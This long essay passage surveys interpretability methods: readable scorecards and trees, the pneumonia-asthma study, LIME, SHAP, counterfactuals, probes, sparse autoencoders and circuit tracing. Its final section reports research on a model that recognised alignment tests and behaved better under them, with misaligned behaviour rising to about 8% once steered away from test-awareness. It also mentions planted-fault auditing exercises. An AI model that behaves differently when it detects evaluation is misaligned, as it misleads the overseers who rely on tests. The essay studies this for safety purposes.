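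Such a table looks simple but is hard to produce. The obvious method, rounding the weights of a logistic regression, can discard inputs that together matter a good deal. For example, weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25 become 5, 6, 0, 0 and 0. Newer algorithms search directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10. One of them, RiskSLIM, produced 2HELPS2B, a score that intensive care doctors use to judge the risk of seizures. According to AIhub, doctors can memorise the score from its name.

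A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that a person tries in order until one applies. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three earlier offences, and no arrest for everybody else. A *decision tree* also asks a series of questions, but each answer determines the next question. The usual algorithms choose one question at a time and never go back to fix a bad choice, so they can produce trees that are larger and less accurate than necessary. On one standard test problem, such an algorithm built a tree with 16 endpoints that was right 69% of the time, while a search over whole trees found one with nine endpoints that was right 73% of the time. When a readable model performs poorly, the cause may therefore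 be the algorithm used to find it rather than the requirement that it be readable.

Räz explains why people can read these models, and finds that they read linear models and trees in quite different ways. In a linear model, a given change in one input has the same effect on the output for every applicant, whatever their other inputs are. This isn't true of a tree, and a reader can't work out one branch from another. The reader has to start at the top and see how the questions divide people into groups.

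Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to read: more inputs, more terms or branches, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more inputs that act in combination. These don't form a single scale. A small tree may combine four or five inputs and still be easy to follow, because each step is a yes-or-no question. But a tree with no limit on its size can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so not every decision tree is readable.

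He also responds to Krishnan's argument that "interpretability" has no precise meaning. He notes that mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether a particular proof works. Likewise, people can say exactly what they understand about a particular scorecard or tree. This seems right, though it doesn't answer Krishnan's other question, whether people need that understanding to reach their goals.

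*Generalized additive models* are more flexible than linear ones because they replace each fixed weight with a curve. For example, the risk from age might be flat until 50 and then climb. Some versions also include pairs of inputs, which developers can draw as heat maps. A widely used version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, fits its curves by cycling through the inputs many times and making a small correction to one curve at a time (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*). It then adds useful pairs and averages the curves over several versions of the model, each trained on a different sample of the data.

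Here is an invented example. A model predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die, and starts every patient at −2.0. It adds 0.8 for one patient's age and subtracts 0.5 because she has asthma:

−2.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.7

This total is the log-odds of death, which the formula from the credit scorecard converts to a risk of about 15%. Without the asthma term, the total is −1.2 and the risk is about 23%. Anyone who reads the model can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and a doctor would immediately ask why.

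### Caruana's pneumonia study

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s. Researchers from several American institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

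The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to admission, because a hospital that followed it might send asthmatics home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks contained other patterns no one had noticed. If doctors had also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might have rated pregnancy as protective too. The team decided that the networks were too risky for a clinical trial and chose the less accurate logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but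 the researchers could see and change that weight.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and fitted a generalized additive model. The model had a curve for each of 46 inputs and a heat map for each of ten pairs of inputs, and it was at least as accurate as the other methods they tried on these data. It showed the asthma effect again, along with two effects that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, probably because such patients also got earlier or more intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably picked up the chest pain effect too, but nobody knew because the rule-based method hadn't produced a rule about it.

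The study is a serious problem for the view that good test results are enough. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the asthma rule, because the patients held back for testing came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. Deleting the rule would probably have made the model look slightly less accurate in those tests. A trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions might have revealed the fault, but only by putting asthmatics at risk.

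However, doctors recognised the fault because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they might not have questioned an error that looked medically reasonable. They also could not get the correct value from the model or the data. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term raises the risk from 15% to 23%, but an asthmatic patient who stays at home may be at much higher risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts could redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk, but the size of the effect would then be the experts' estimate.

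The second half of the paper shows that this kind of model gets harder to read as it grows. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, this time with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. They explained individual predictions by sorting the terms by how much each added to a patient's risk. For one high-risk patient, the top six were all drugs, most of them for cancer or its side effects. These explanations are faithful, because the sorted numbers are the ones the model adds up. But each explanation covers only one patient, and doctors are unlikely to look through 4,456 graphs for another rule like the one about asthma. Caruana and colleagues call the model intelligible, which is true of its individual predictions but hardly of the model as a whole.

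### Partly readable designs

Short formulas don't work for images. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and her co-authors question whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. For such data, they accept networks that people can only partly read. One such network compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images and bases its answer on the matches. They liken it to an estate agent who justifies a price by pointing to similar houses. A person can see which parts the network matched and judge whether they look alike, but can't fully follow how it measured the similarity.

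A *concept bottleneck model* predicts in two stages. To grade arthritis from an X-ray of a knee, a network first estimates concepts that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. A simple second model then calculates the grade from those estimates alone. If the network detects bone spurs where the radiologist sees none, she can correct that estimate and get a new grade. The first stage remains opaque, but she can check its results against the image.

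This design works as intended only if each number represents only the concept in its label, and training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the first stage gives the probability of bone spurs as 0.91 for one patient and 0.93 for another. A radiologist will read both as "yes". But if the developers train the two stages together to predict the grade, the small difference may encode something that isn't on the list, such as the patient's age or the hospital's type of scanner. Researchers call this *leakage*. The second stage can use the hidden information, so accuracy may rise while the explanation becomes less faithful. If the radiologist replaces 0.93 with 1, she also erases the hidden information, and the new grade may be worse even though her correction was right.

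Developers can limit leakage by training the first stage separately, on concepts that experts have labelled, and by passing only yes-or-no answers to the next stage. But these answers omit the model's uncertainty about borderline cases, and a particular combination of them can still encode hidden information. Developers can check for leakage more directly by training a probe to predict the scanner from the concept scores. If the probe does better than the true concepts would allow, the scores contain extra information about the scanner.

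Models that combine known equations with learned parts, such as equations of motion with a learned friction term, have a similar weakness. Suppose an engineer calculates a cart's acceleration as the motor's force minus the learned friction, divided by the cart's mass. Anyone can read the equation, but if she enters too low a mass, training will compensate by making the friction too high. The predictions may fit every test run that used the same motor force but go wrong when the force changes. To find the error, she has to measure the mass or the friction independently.

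A more modest option is to guarantee a single fact about a model that is otherwise hard to read. A bank can require that more debt never raises an applicant's score. The applicant still can't follow the calculation, but she knows that paying off debt won't lower her score.

### Misreading and bad inputs

Rudin and her co-authors claim only that readable models let people decide whether to trust them, and that this may well lead to distrust. Someone can also read every term of a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, as with the house price model that gave extra rooms a negative weight.

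The most tempting mistake is to read the model's curves as causal. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death rises slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement and changes in health insurance explain the first jump, but they warn that either jump could be due to chance in the sample or to something nobody measured. The curves can also change shape if developers add or remove another input and retrain the model. The Rashomon effect that Breiman described is another reason for caution. In her interview with Scallan, Rudin recommends looking at the whole Rashomon set before deciding which inputs matter.

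Bad inputs are harder to deal with, because a model can be readable even when its input numbers don't mean what they seem to. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and there were no values between 40 and 120. Staff had entered zero when they hadn't measured the heart rate or assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the curve looked strange, which is a point in favour of readable models. A blood test called BUN caused a subtler problem. Patients without a result had a lower risk, presumably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked healthy. If a hospital began to test everyone, a missing result would no longer mean the same thing, and the curve wouldn't show the change.

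The experiment by Liyanage and Thayasivam shows how easily someone could read too much into even a correct description of a model. They trained an additive model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and tuned it to reduce the gap between the shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, with almost no loss of accuracy. That drop doesn't show that the model treated men and women more alike, because occupation and other inputs are correlated with sex, and their curves may carry much of the same information. To check whether it did, an auditor has to compare the predictions for men and women, which she could do just as well with a black box.

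## The view that an opaque model can be explained after the fact

A bank that takes Rudin's advice and looks for a readable model may find that its black box still predicts defaults better. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) explains, for example, that random forests often predict far better than a single decision tree but are harder to interpret. Defenders of post-hoc explanation would let the bank keep the more accurate model and explain its outputs separately. Many banks face this choice. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites a finding that 54% of European banks used AI to assess borrowers in November 2024.

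Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue for explanation methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. Such methods work on any kind of model, including kinds not yet invented, and developers can use them to compare very different models in the same terms. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that an applicant who is refused a loan doesn't need to follow a calculation with millions of variables to contest the refusal or get a loan next year. They add that the bank can help her without revealing trade secrets.

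### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, fits a simple model that imitates the black box near a single case. Suppose a classifier decides whether messages from online discussion groups are about atheism or Christianity. To explain one decision, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the message by deleting random words, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain. The fitting procedure minimises

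Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. A cap on the number of words, such as six or ten, keeps the linear model short enough to read. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

One such classifier labelled 94% of the messages correctly in an ordinary test. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words. Its accuracy was lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but higher on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, at 69.0% compared with 57.3% for the first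 classifier. They showed explanations of both classifiers' predictions to people without expertise in machine learning, most of whom picked the second classifier as the better one.

This is good evidence that explanations can expose a fault that an ordinary accuracy test misses. The test on the new web pages exposed it too, so a defender of tested performance could reply that the original test was poor. But that second test didn't show which words to remove.

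In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. LIME can easily show a reliance on snow, because snow fills whole patches of a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME's method of greying out patches could not explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro".

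LIME's answer also depends on how quickly the weights shrink with distance. In an invented example, a model's estimate of default risk falls steadily as income rises to £30,000 and stays flat above that. For an applicant who earns £32,000, LIME's output will show that income doesn't matter if only incomes within £1,000 of hers get weight, but that it matters a good deal if incomes £10,000 away get weight too. Both answers are right about the incomes they cover, and no general rule determines which range to use. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) lists the difficulty of defining "local" among the weaknesses of such methods. LIME also chooses the altered copies at random, which adds some uncertainty.

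### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which Belle and Papantonis describe as an industry standard. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs, or features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one applicant and a baseline output.

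Here is an invented example with two features. A model estimates the following risks of default:

| Applicant | Default risk |
|---|---|
| Neither high debt nor low income | 0.10 |
| High debt only | 0.20 |
| Low income only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 |

An applicant with both features has a risk of 0.60, which is 0.50 above the baseline of 0.10. The calculation divides this rise between debt and income. If debt comes first, it raises the risk by 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.20. If it comes after income, it raises the risk by 0.30, from 0.30 to 0.60. Debt's share is the average, 0.20. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its share is 0.30, and the two shares add up to the full rise of 0.50.

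With n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the model's output when only those features are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are more than 500,000 such sets for each feature, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

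Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive way of sharing credit among features that meets three conditions. The shares and the baseline must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get no credit. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's share must not fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three conditions, but Lundberg and Lee found weights with which a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values.

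A division that meets these conditions still may not show an applicant how much her risk would change if she acted on it. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with a risk below 0.35. An applicant with a risk of 0.60 learns that debt contributed 0.20, so she concludes that paying it off would lower her risk to 0.40 and she would still be refused. Paying it off would actually lower her risk to 0.30, and she would get the loan. Debt by itself adds 0.10, income by itself adds 0.20, and the combination adds a further 0.20. The Shapley value splits that further 0.20 equally between debt and income, but paying off the debt removes all of it.

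### Baselines and missing features

The example compared the applicant with a baseline applicant who had neither problem. The bank could instead use a baseline applicant who also has a low income but little debt. The two then differ only in debt, so the explanation attributes the whole 0.30 difference in their risks to debt and none to income.

SHAP usually compares an applicant with many past cases. Most models can't produce an output when a feature is missing, so the software has to fill in a value. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging over cases that share the features already known. To simplify the calculation, they also allow software to treat the features as independent and draw the missing values from the whole dataset.

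Suppose half the bank's past applicants had both problems and half had neither, so the average risk is 0.35. The calculation requires a risk for someone with high debt and unknown income. If the software treats the features as independent, it fills in a low income half the time and gets the average of 0.20 and 0.60, or 0.40. If it draws only on past applicants with high debt, it always fills in a low income and gets 0.60.

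| Comparison | Debt's share | Income's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither problem | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| An applicant with low income only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Past applicants, features treated as independent | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Past applicants, missing values taken from similar cases | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

All four rows are correct calculations for the same applicant and model. The proof that Shapley values are unique doesn't help anyone choose between them, because it applies only after someone has decided what a missing feature means.

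Both ways of using past applicants have a drawback. Treating the features as independent means running the model on people with high debt and a good income. No such person appears in the records, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. Taking values from similar cases avoids this but can give credit to a feature the model ignores. If the model used only income, debt would still get half the credit in this dataset, because an applicant's debt reveals her income. An auditor who used this method to check whether a model relies on race could reach the wrong conclusion.

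### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation would tell the applicant that she would get the loan if she had little debt. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that it would have approved him at £45,000. They define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change to the inputs that produces the desired output.

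To find one, a computer leaves the trained model alone and searches for an altered set of inputs x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the person's real data, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the real and altered data. The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises large changes. The computer raises λ, which makes missing the target more costly, until the output is close enough to y′.

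Someone has to decide how to measure distance, since a £1,000 change in income has no natural equivalent in late payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations in which only one or two inputs change.

They show how much the choice matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam scores and their race. For each student, they searched for the smallest change that would lead the network to predict an average grade. These are the results for one Black student:

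| Measure of distance | Earlier grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (her real data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, not adjusted for typical variation | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, adjusted | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, adjusted | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The unadjusted measure produces an impossible grade average, because grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades counts as small. The two adjusted measures produce more sensible results. All three produce counterfactuals that change the student's race, which shows that the network's prediction depended on it. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it covers only one of many ways to reach the desired output.

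A counterfactual is true of the model but may still be poor advice. The search changes one input and holds the others fixed, but an applicant who takes a better-paid job also starts again at zero years with her new employer, which the model may count against her. Wachter and colleagues reply that people also use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and that these errors usually affect one entry at a time. This defence works when the applicant wants to check her records, but not when she wants to know what to do next. They also recommend giving several different counterfactuals, since the smallest change may be one she can't make.

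Counterfactual explanations work less well for images. A change too small to see can make a network give a picture an entirely different label. Such a change meets the definition of a counterfactual, but it doesn't help anyone understand the label.

### What people ask for

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to argue that people normally explain things to each other by picking one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. They rarely expect a complete list. They respond better to causes than to probabilities, so a statistical generalisation about similar borrowers will not satisfy an applicant unless it comes with a reason why those borrowers default. They also adapt an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

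Miller's most important finding for post-hoc methods is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some other outcome, which he calls the foil. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and his co-authors add that this can make explaining easier, because a complete answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her but approved her brother doesn't need to hear about anything they have in common.

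A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that would alter the outcome. When there are only two possible outcomes, this works well as an explanation of why one occurred rather than the other. For cases with more outcomes, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes between these two kinds of explanation. A doctor may want to know why a system recommended surgery rather than a particular drug, but the smallest change to the patient's data that alters the recommendation might lead to a third treatment.

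Miller's work also helps explain the baseline problem. The rows of the SHAP table differ partly because they are answers to different questions, so it is reasonable for them to differ. One row explains why this applicant's risk is higher than that of a very safe borrower with neither problem, and another explains why it is higher than that of someone on a similar income. But the foil is usually set by the bank or a software default, and the applicant may not know which one it is. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch inside organisations, where engineers hand over a ranked list of features but the people who must decide want to know how a feasible change would affect the prediction.

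However, Miller's findings are about the explanations people give and accept, and he notes that cognitive biases affect which causes they select. An explanation could suit those habits and still be wrong about the model. Defenders of post-hoc methods also have to show that a partly false explanation can give real understanding.

### Idealization

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues for this by comparing post-hoc explanations with scientific models. He agrees with critics that LIME's linear model calculates its output differently from a neural network and sometimes gives different answers, but he denies that this prevents it from providing much understanding. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules don't interact, and its predictions fail under some conditions, such as high pressure. Yet a student who learns it understands gases better. Philosophers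 of science call such deliberately false assumptions *idealizations*.

Fleisher thinks the idealizations in LIME have the same three benefits as idealizations in science. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They can also show that a factor is unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, as the gas law does with the forces between molecules and LIME does with the patches it greys out. Finally, they can leave out factors that do matter, to isolate one pattern. For example, biologists use a model with an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. LIME similarly ignores large changes to an applicant's data and focuses on the small ones she is more likely to make.

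This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an explanation must be worthless because it is partly false. It doesn't show that a particular LIME explanation is good, since a badly mistaken model can also be simple and leave things out. The comparison is weakest for factors set to zero. Physicists can work out when the forces between molecules are too small to matter, but LIME keeps only a fixed number of features, so it may give zero weight to a feature that affected the decision. Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at present, and he defends the general approach rather than the typical explanation a bank would produce today.

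Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a successful idealization from a deceptive one. She describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption simplified the calculation but did not last, because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways. In the account of idealization that she and Fleisher both draw on, a model may distort only what makes no difference to what it explains. Sullivan adds that what an explanation of an AI system may distort depends on its purpose.

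Based on this account, she proposes testing a post-hoc explanation by removing the features it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the black box still makes the same decision. The SHAP calculation that gave income a share of zero fails this test, because without the low income, the applicant's risk would be 0.20 and the bank would approve the loan. The calculation still correctly explains why the applicant is a greater risk than other people on low incomes, but she would be wrong to conclude from it that her income did not affect the refusal.

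Some purposes tolerate more error than others. Sullivan thinks an explanation that is only probably right may be good enough for a developer looking for faults, while a loan applicant may want the actual reason she was refused. The applicant is also less likely to notice when an explanation fails, because few borrowers know when to trust LIME in the way that physicists know roughly when to trust the ideal gas law. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealizations, partly because they don't match the black box closely enough and people can manipulate them to hide the feature that mattered most.

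She applies the same standard to counterfactuals. Each one may be true of the model, but someone still has to choose which to present. The law school could fix a Black student's race at its real value, search again, and tell her what exam score would have given her an average prediction. That might help if the student plans to retake the exam. If she wants to know whether the network discriminated against her, she needs to be told that it would have predicted a higher grade for a white student with the same results, and this counterfactual would leave that out.

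## The view that trained networks should be studied from the inside

LIME and SHAP can work with only a model's inputs and outputs, so a bank that uses them this way learns no more about its own neural network than an outsider could by sending it queries. But because the bank also has the weights, it can record the activation of every unit for any applicant, change one of them, and run the rest of the network to see the effect on the score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations based on experiments like this.

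Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from a company that sells interpretability tools, compares studying networks from the inside with biology. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things from indirect and imperfect measurements. Someone who has a network's weights can measure every part exactly and repeat an experiment as often as she can pay for the computing. Auditors call this white-box access. But in how well people can understand it, the network is at best a grey box, because they can work out the meaning of only some of what they measure.

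If the bank printed out the activations for one refused applicant, the list would be complete and accurate, but neither she nor the loan officer could use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned to add numbers the way hours add up on a clock. Researchers had all of its weights but only later worked out that it used a Fourier transform, which roughly means it turned the numbers into angles and combined those. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

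### Probes

Suppose the bank leaves applicants' sex out of its data and wants to know whether the network has reconstructed it from other entries, such as occupation. It can take several thousand past applicants whose sex it knows, run their data through the network, record the activations in one layer, and train a probe to predict sex from those activations. The probe is usually a logistic regression, like the credit scorecard, but its inputs are activations instead of debts and late payments, and its output is the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman. If half the applicants are women and the probe correctly classifies 90% of those it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about sex.

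A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Many image networks have a unit that detects dogs' heads, and units just before it that detect snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will find a "dog detector", because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well. But the probe combined those features itself, and the network hadn't yet done so at that layer. Researchers can partly check for this problem with control tasks, which measure how well the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels.

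The probe's training examples also affect what it detects. If most of the women in the bank's sample are nurses, the probe may be detecting nurses rather than women.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to look for. The obvious alternative is to check what activates each unit, one at a time. This worked fairly well for early image networks, in which researchers found units that responded to wheels or cars. In language models, however, most units responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has units by overlapping them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for this hypothesis.

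A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns a layer's activations a into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximate copy â from the features alone. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the features' strengths).

The first term penalises a bad copy, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

Suppose a bank's language model reads letters from borrowers, and one layer has only two units for three concepts. Debt at strength s gives the activations (s, 0), illness gives (0, s), and divorce gives (0.7s, 0.7s). A letter that produces (2.1, 2.1) could be about debt and illness, each at strength 2.1, or about divorce at strength 3. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly. The autoencoder's penalty is 4.2λ for debt and illness but only 3λ for divorce, so training favours divorce. This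 is usually right if borrowers rarely mention debt and illness together, but when a letter does mention both, the autoencoder will still describe it as about divorce. The preference for few features is an assumption about how the network stores concepts, and reproducing the activations accurately doesn't confirm it.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, or have another language model do so. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent", but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Autoencoders also reconstruct a network's activations imperfectly. Larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, so a network may contain a concept that an autoencoder didn't find.

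### Circuits and interventions

Even a complete list of features wouldn't explain how the network computes one feature from another. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes networks in terms of features, the weights that connect them, and circuits, which combine the two. One image network, for example, detects a car partly by combining wheel detection with other visual signals above the wheels.

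To trace a circuit in a language model, a researcher runs the model on a single prompt, lists the active features, and estimates how much each one contributed to features in later layers. She then works backwards from the answer, keeping the largest contributions. In Amodei's example, the prompt is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". For large models, researchers often replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute and trace the steps through that, so the circuit they find is a hypothesis about the original network.

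They can test it by intervening. If they replace the "Texas" feature with the one for California and the answer changes to Sacramento, the intermediate step was real. An intervention can also add a direction v to the activations, so that

a′ = a + αv,

where α sets the size of the change. Researchers call this steering. Anthropic used a similar method to amplify a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

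The bank could follow up its probe with an intervention. It could replace each applicant's activation along the direction given by the probe's weights with the average over all applicants, which removes most of what the probe detected, and compare the scores before and after. If the scores for women change, something along that direction affects their scores. It might still be occupation rather than sex, since the probe may have picked up both.

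Removing an activation means replacing it with another value, because later layers need a number as input. Zero may be a value the network never normally produces, and an average depends on which cases the researcher averages over. SHAP has the same difficulty with missing features. A network can also compensate for a removed part, which researchers call self-repair, so the part may have been contributing to the output even if removing it doesn't change the output.

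### Understanding the whole network

Some researchers want to use these methods to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. Olah wants this mainly because so many of a network's computations are correlated that it is easy to find evidence for a wrong idea about it, as with the dog detector. He would begin with small circuits, where a claim can be precise enough to check mathematically, and build larger claims on those. He compares this to a computer program, which people rarely read as machine instructions but can always reduce to them to settle a dispute.

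Olah also wants to be able to say that a model will *never* lie to or manipulate its users. Ordinary tests can't establish this, since they measure average performance on a sample of cases. He thinks a complete list of features might let researchers cover everything a model can do, but he calls the idea highly speculative and gives it a significant chance of failing.

Amodei compares the goal of interpretability research to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including a tendency to deceive. In 2025 he set Anthropic the target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and said he would bet strongly that the field would have an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also mentions that mortgage lenders cannot use opaque models because the law requires explanations.

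As evidence of progress, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately put a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But finding a planted fault is easier than certifying that a model has none, because the searchers know a fault exists.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares full understanding to a programmer's debugger. Programmers without one add print statements to their code and guess at the fault from limited output. With a debugger, they often discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

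Gao argues that researchers can measure their progress towards this goal. They can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written description and see whether the model gets worse. To test a circuit, they can replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour survives. Gao and his colleagues average over all the training data, which is a harder test than averaging over examples of the task, because those examples carry information about the task. He admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures available.

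His best evidence is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a small language model using more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and it left out the rest of the network. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of about the same complexity with around half a dozen channels and units, but it did so by training new models with very few connections. The work is therefore closer to Rudin's programme than to the study of existing black boxes, though Gao guesses that the method could extend to those.

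Work on internals has sometimes improved models as well. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts of Stanford, gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new attribution method to find an image classifier better than any before it.

### Solving one problem at a time

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to share the goal of complete reverse-engineering, but announced a change of course in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now starts from a safety problem, such as models that behave differently when they detect a test. It then picks a task on a current model that would show progress on that problem, tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and measures whether they work.

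The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, and for months judged its work by how closely the autoencoders reproduced the original activations with a given number of features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024 because nobody could say what a somewhat better reconstruction was useful for. When the team tried practical tasks instead, autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but did worse than plain probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

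An investigation at Anthropic supports the same point. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real user, then used it to steer the model away from treating the situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

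Nanda and colleagues stress that this worked even though the researchers understood very little about the model's workings, and that the simple subtraction did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. They also acknowledge that the difference between the two prompts might itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case steering would have caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. They don't think this happened, but because it is possible, the experiment gives better reason to doubt the 0% figure than to accept the 8% figure.

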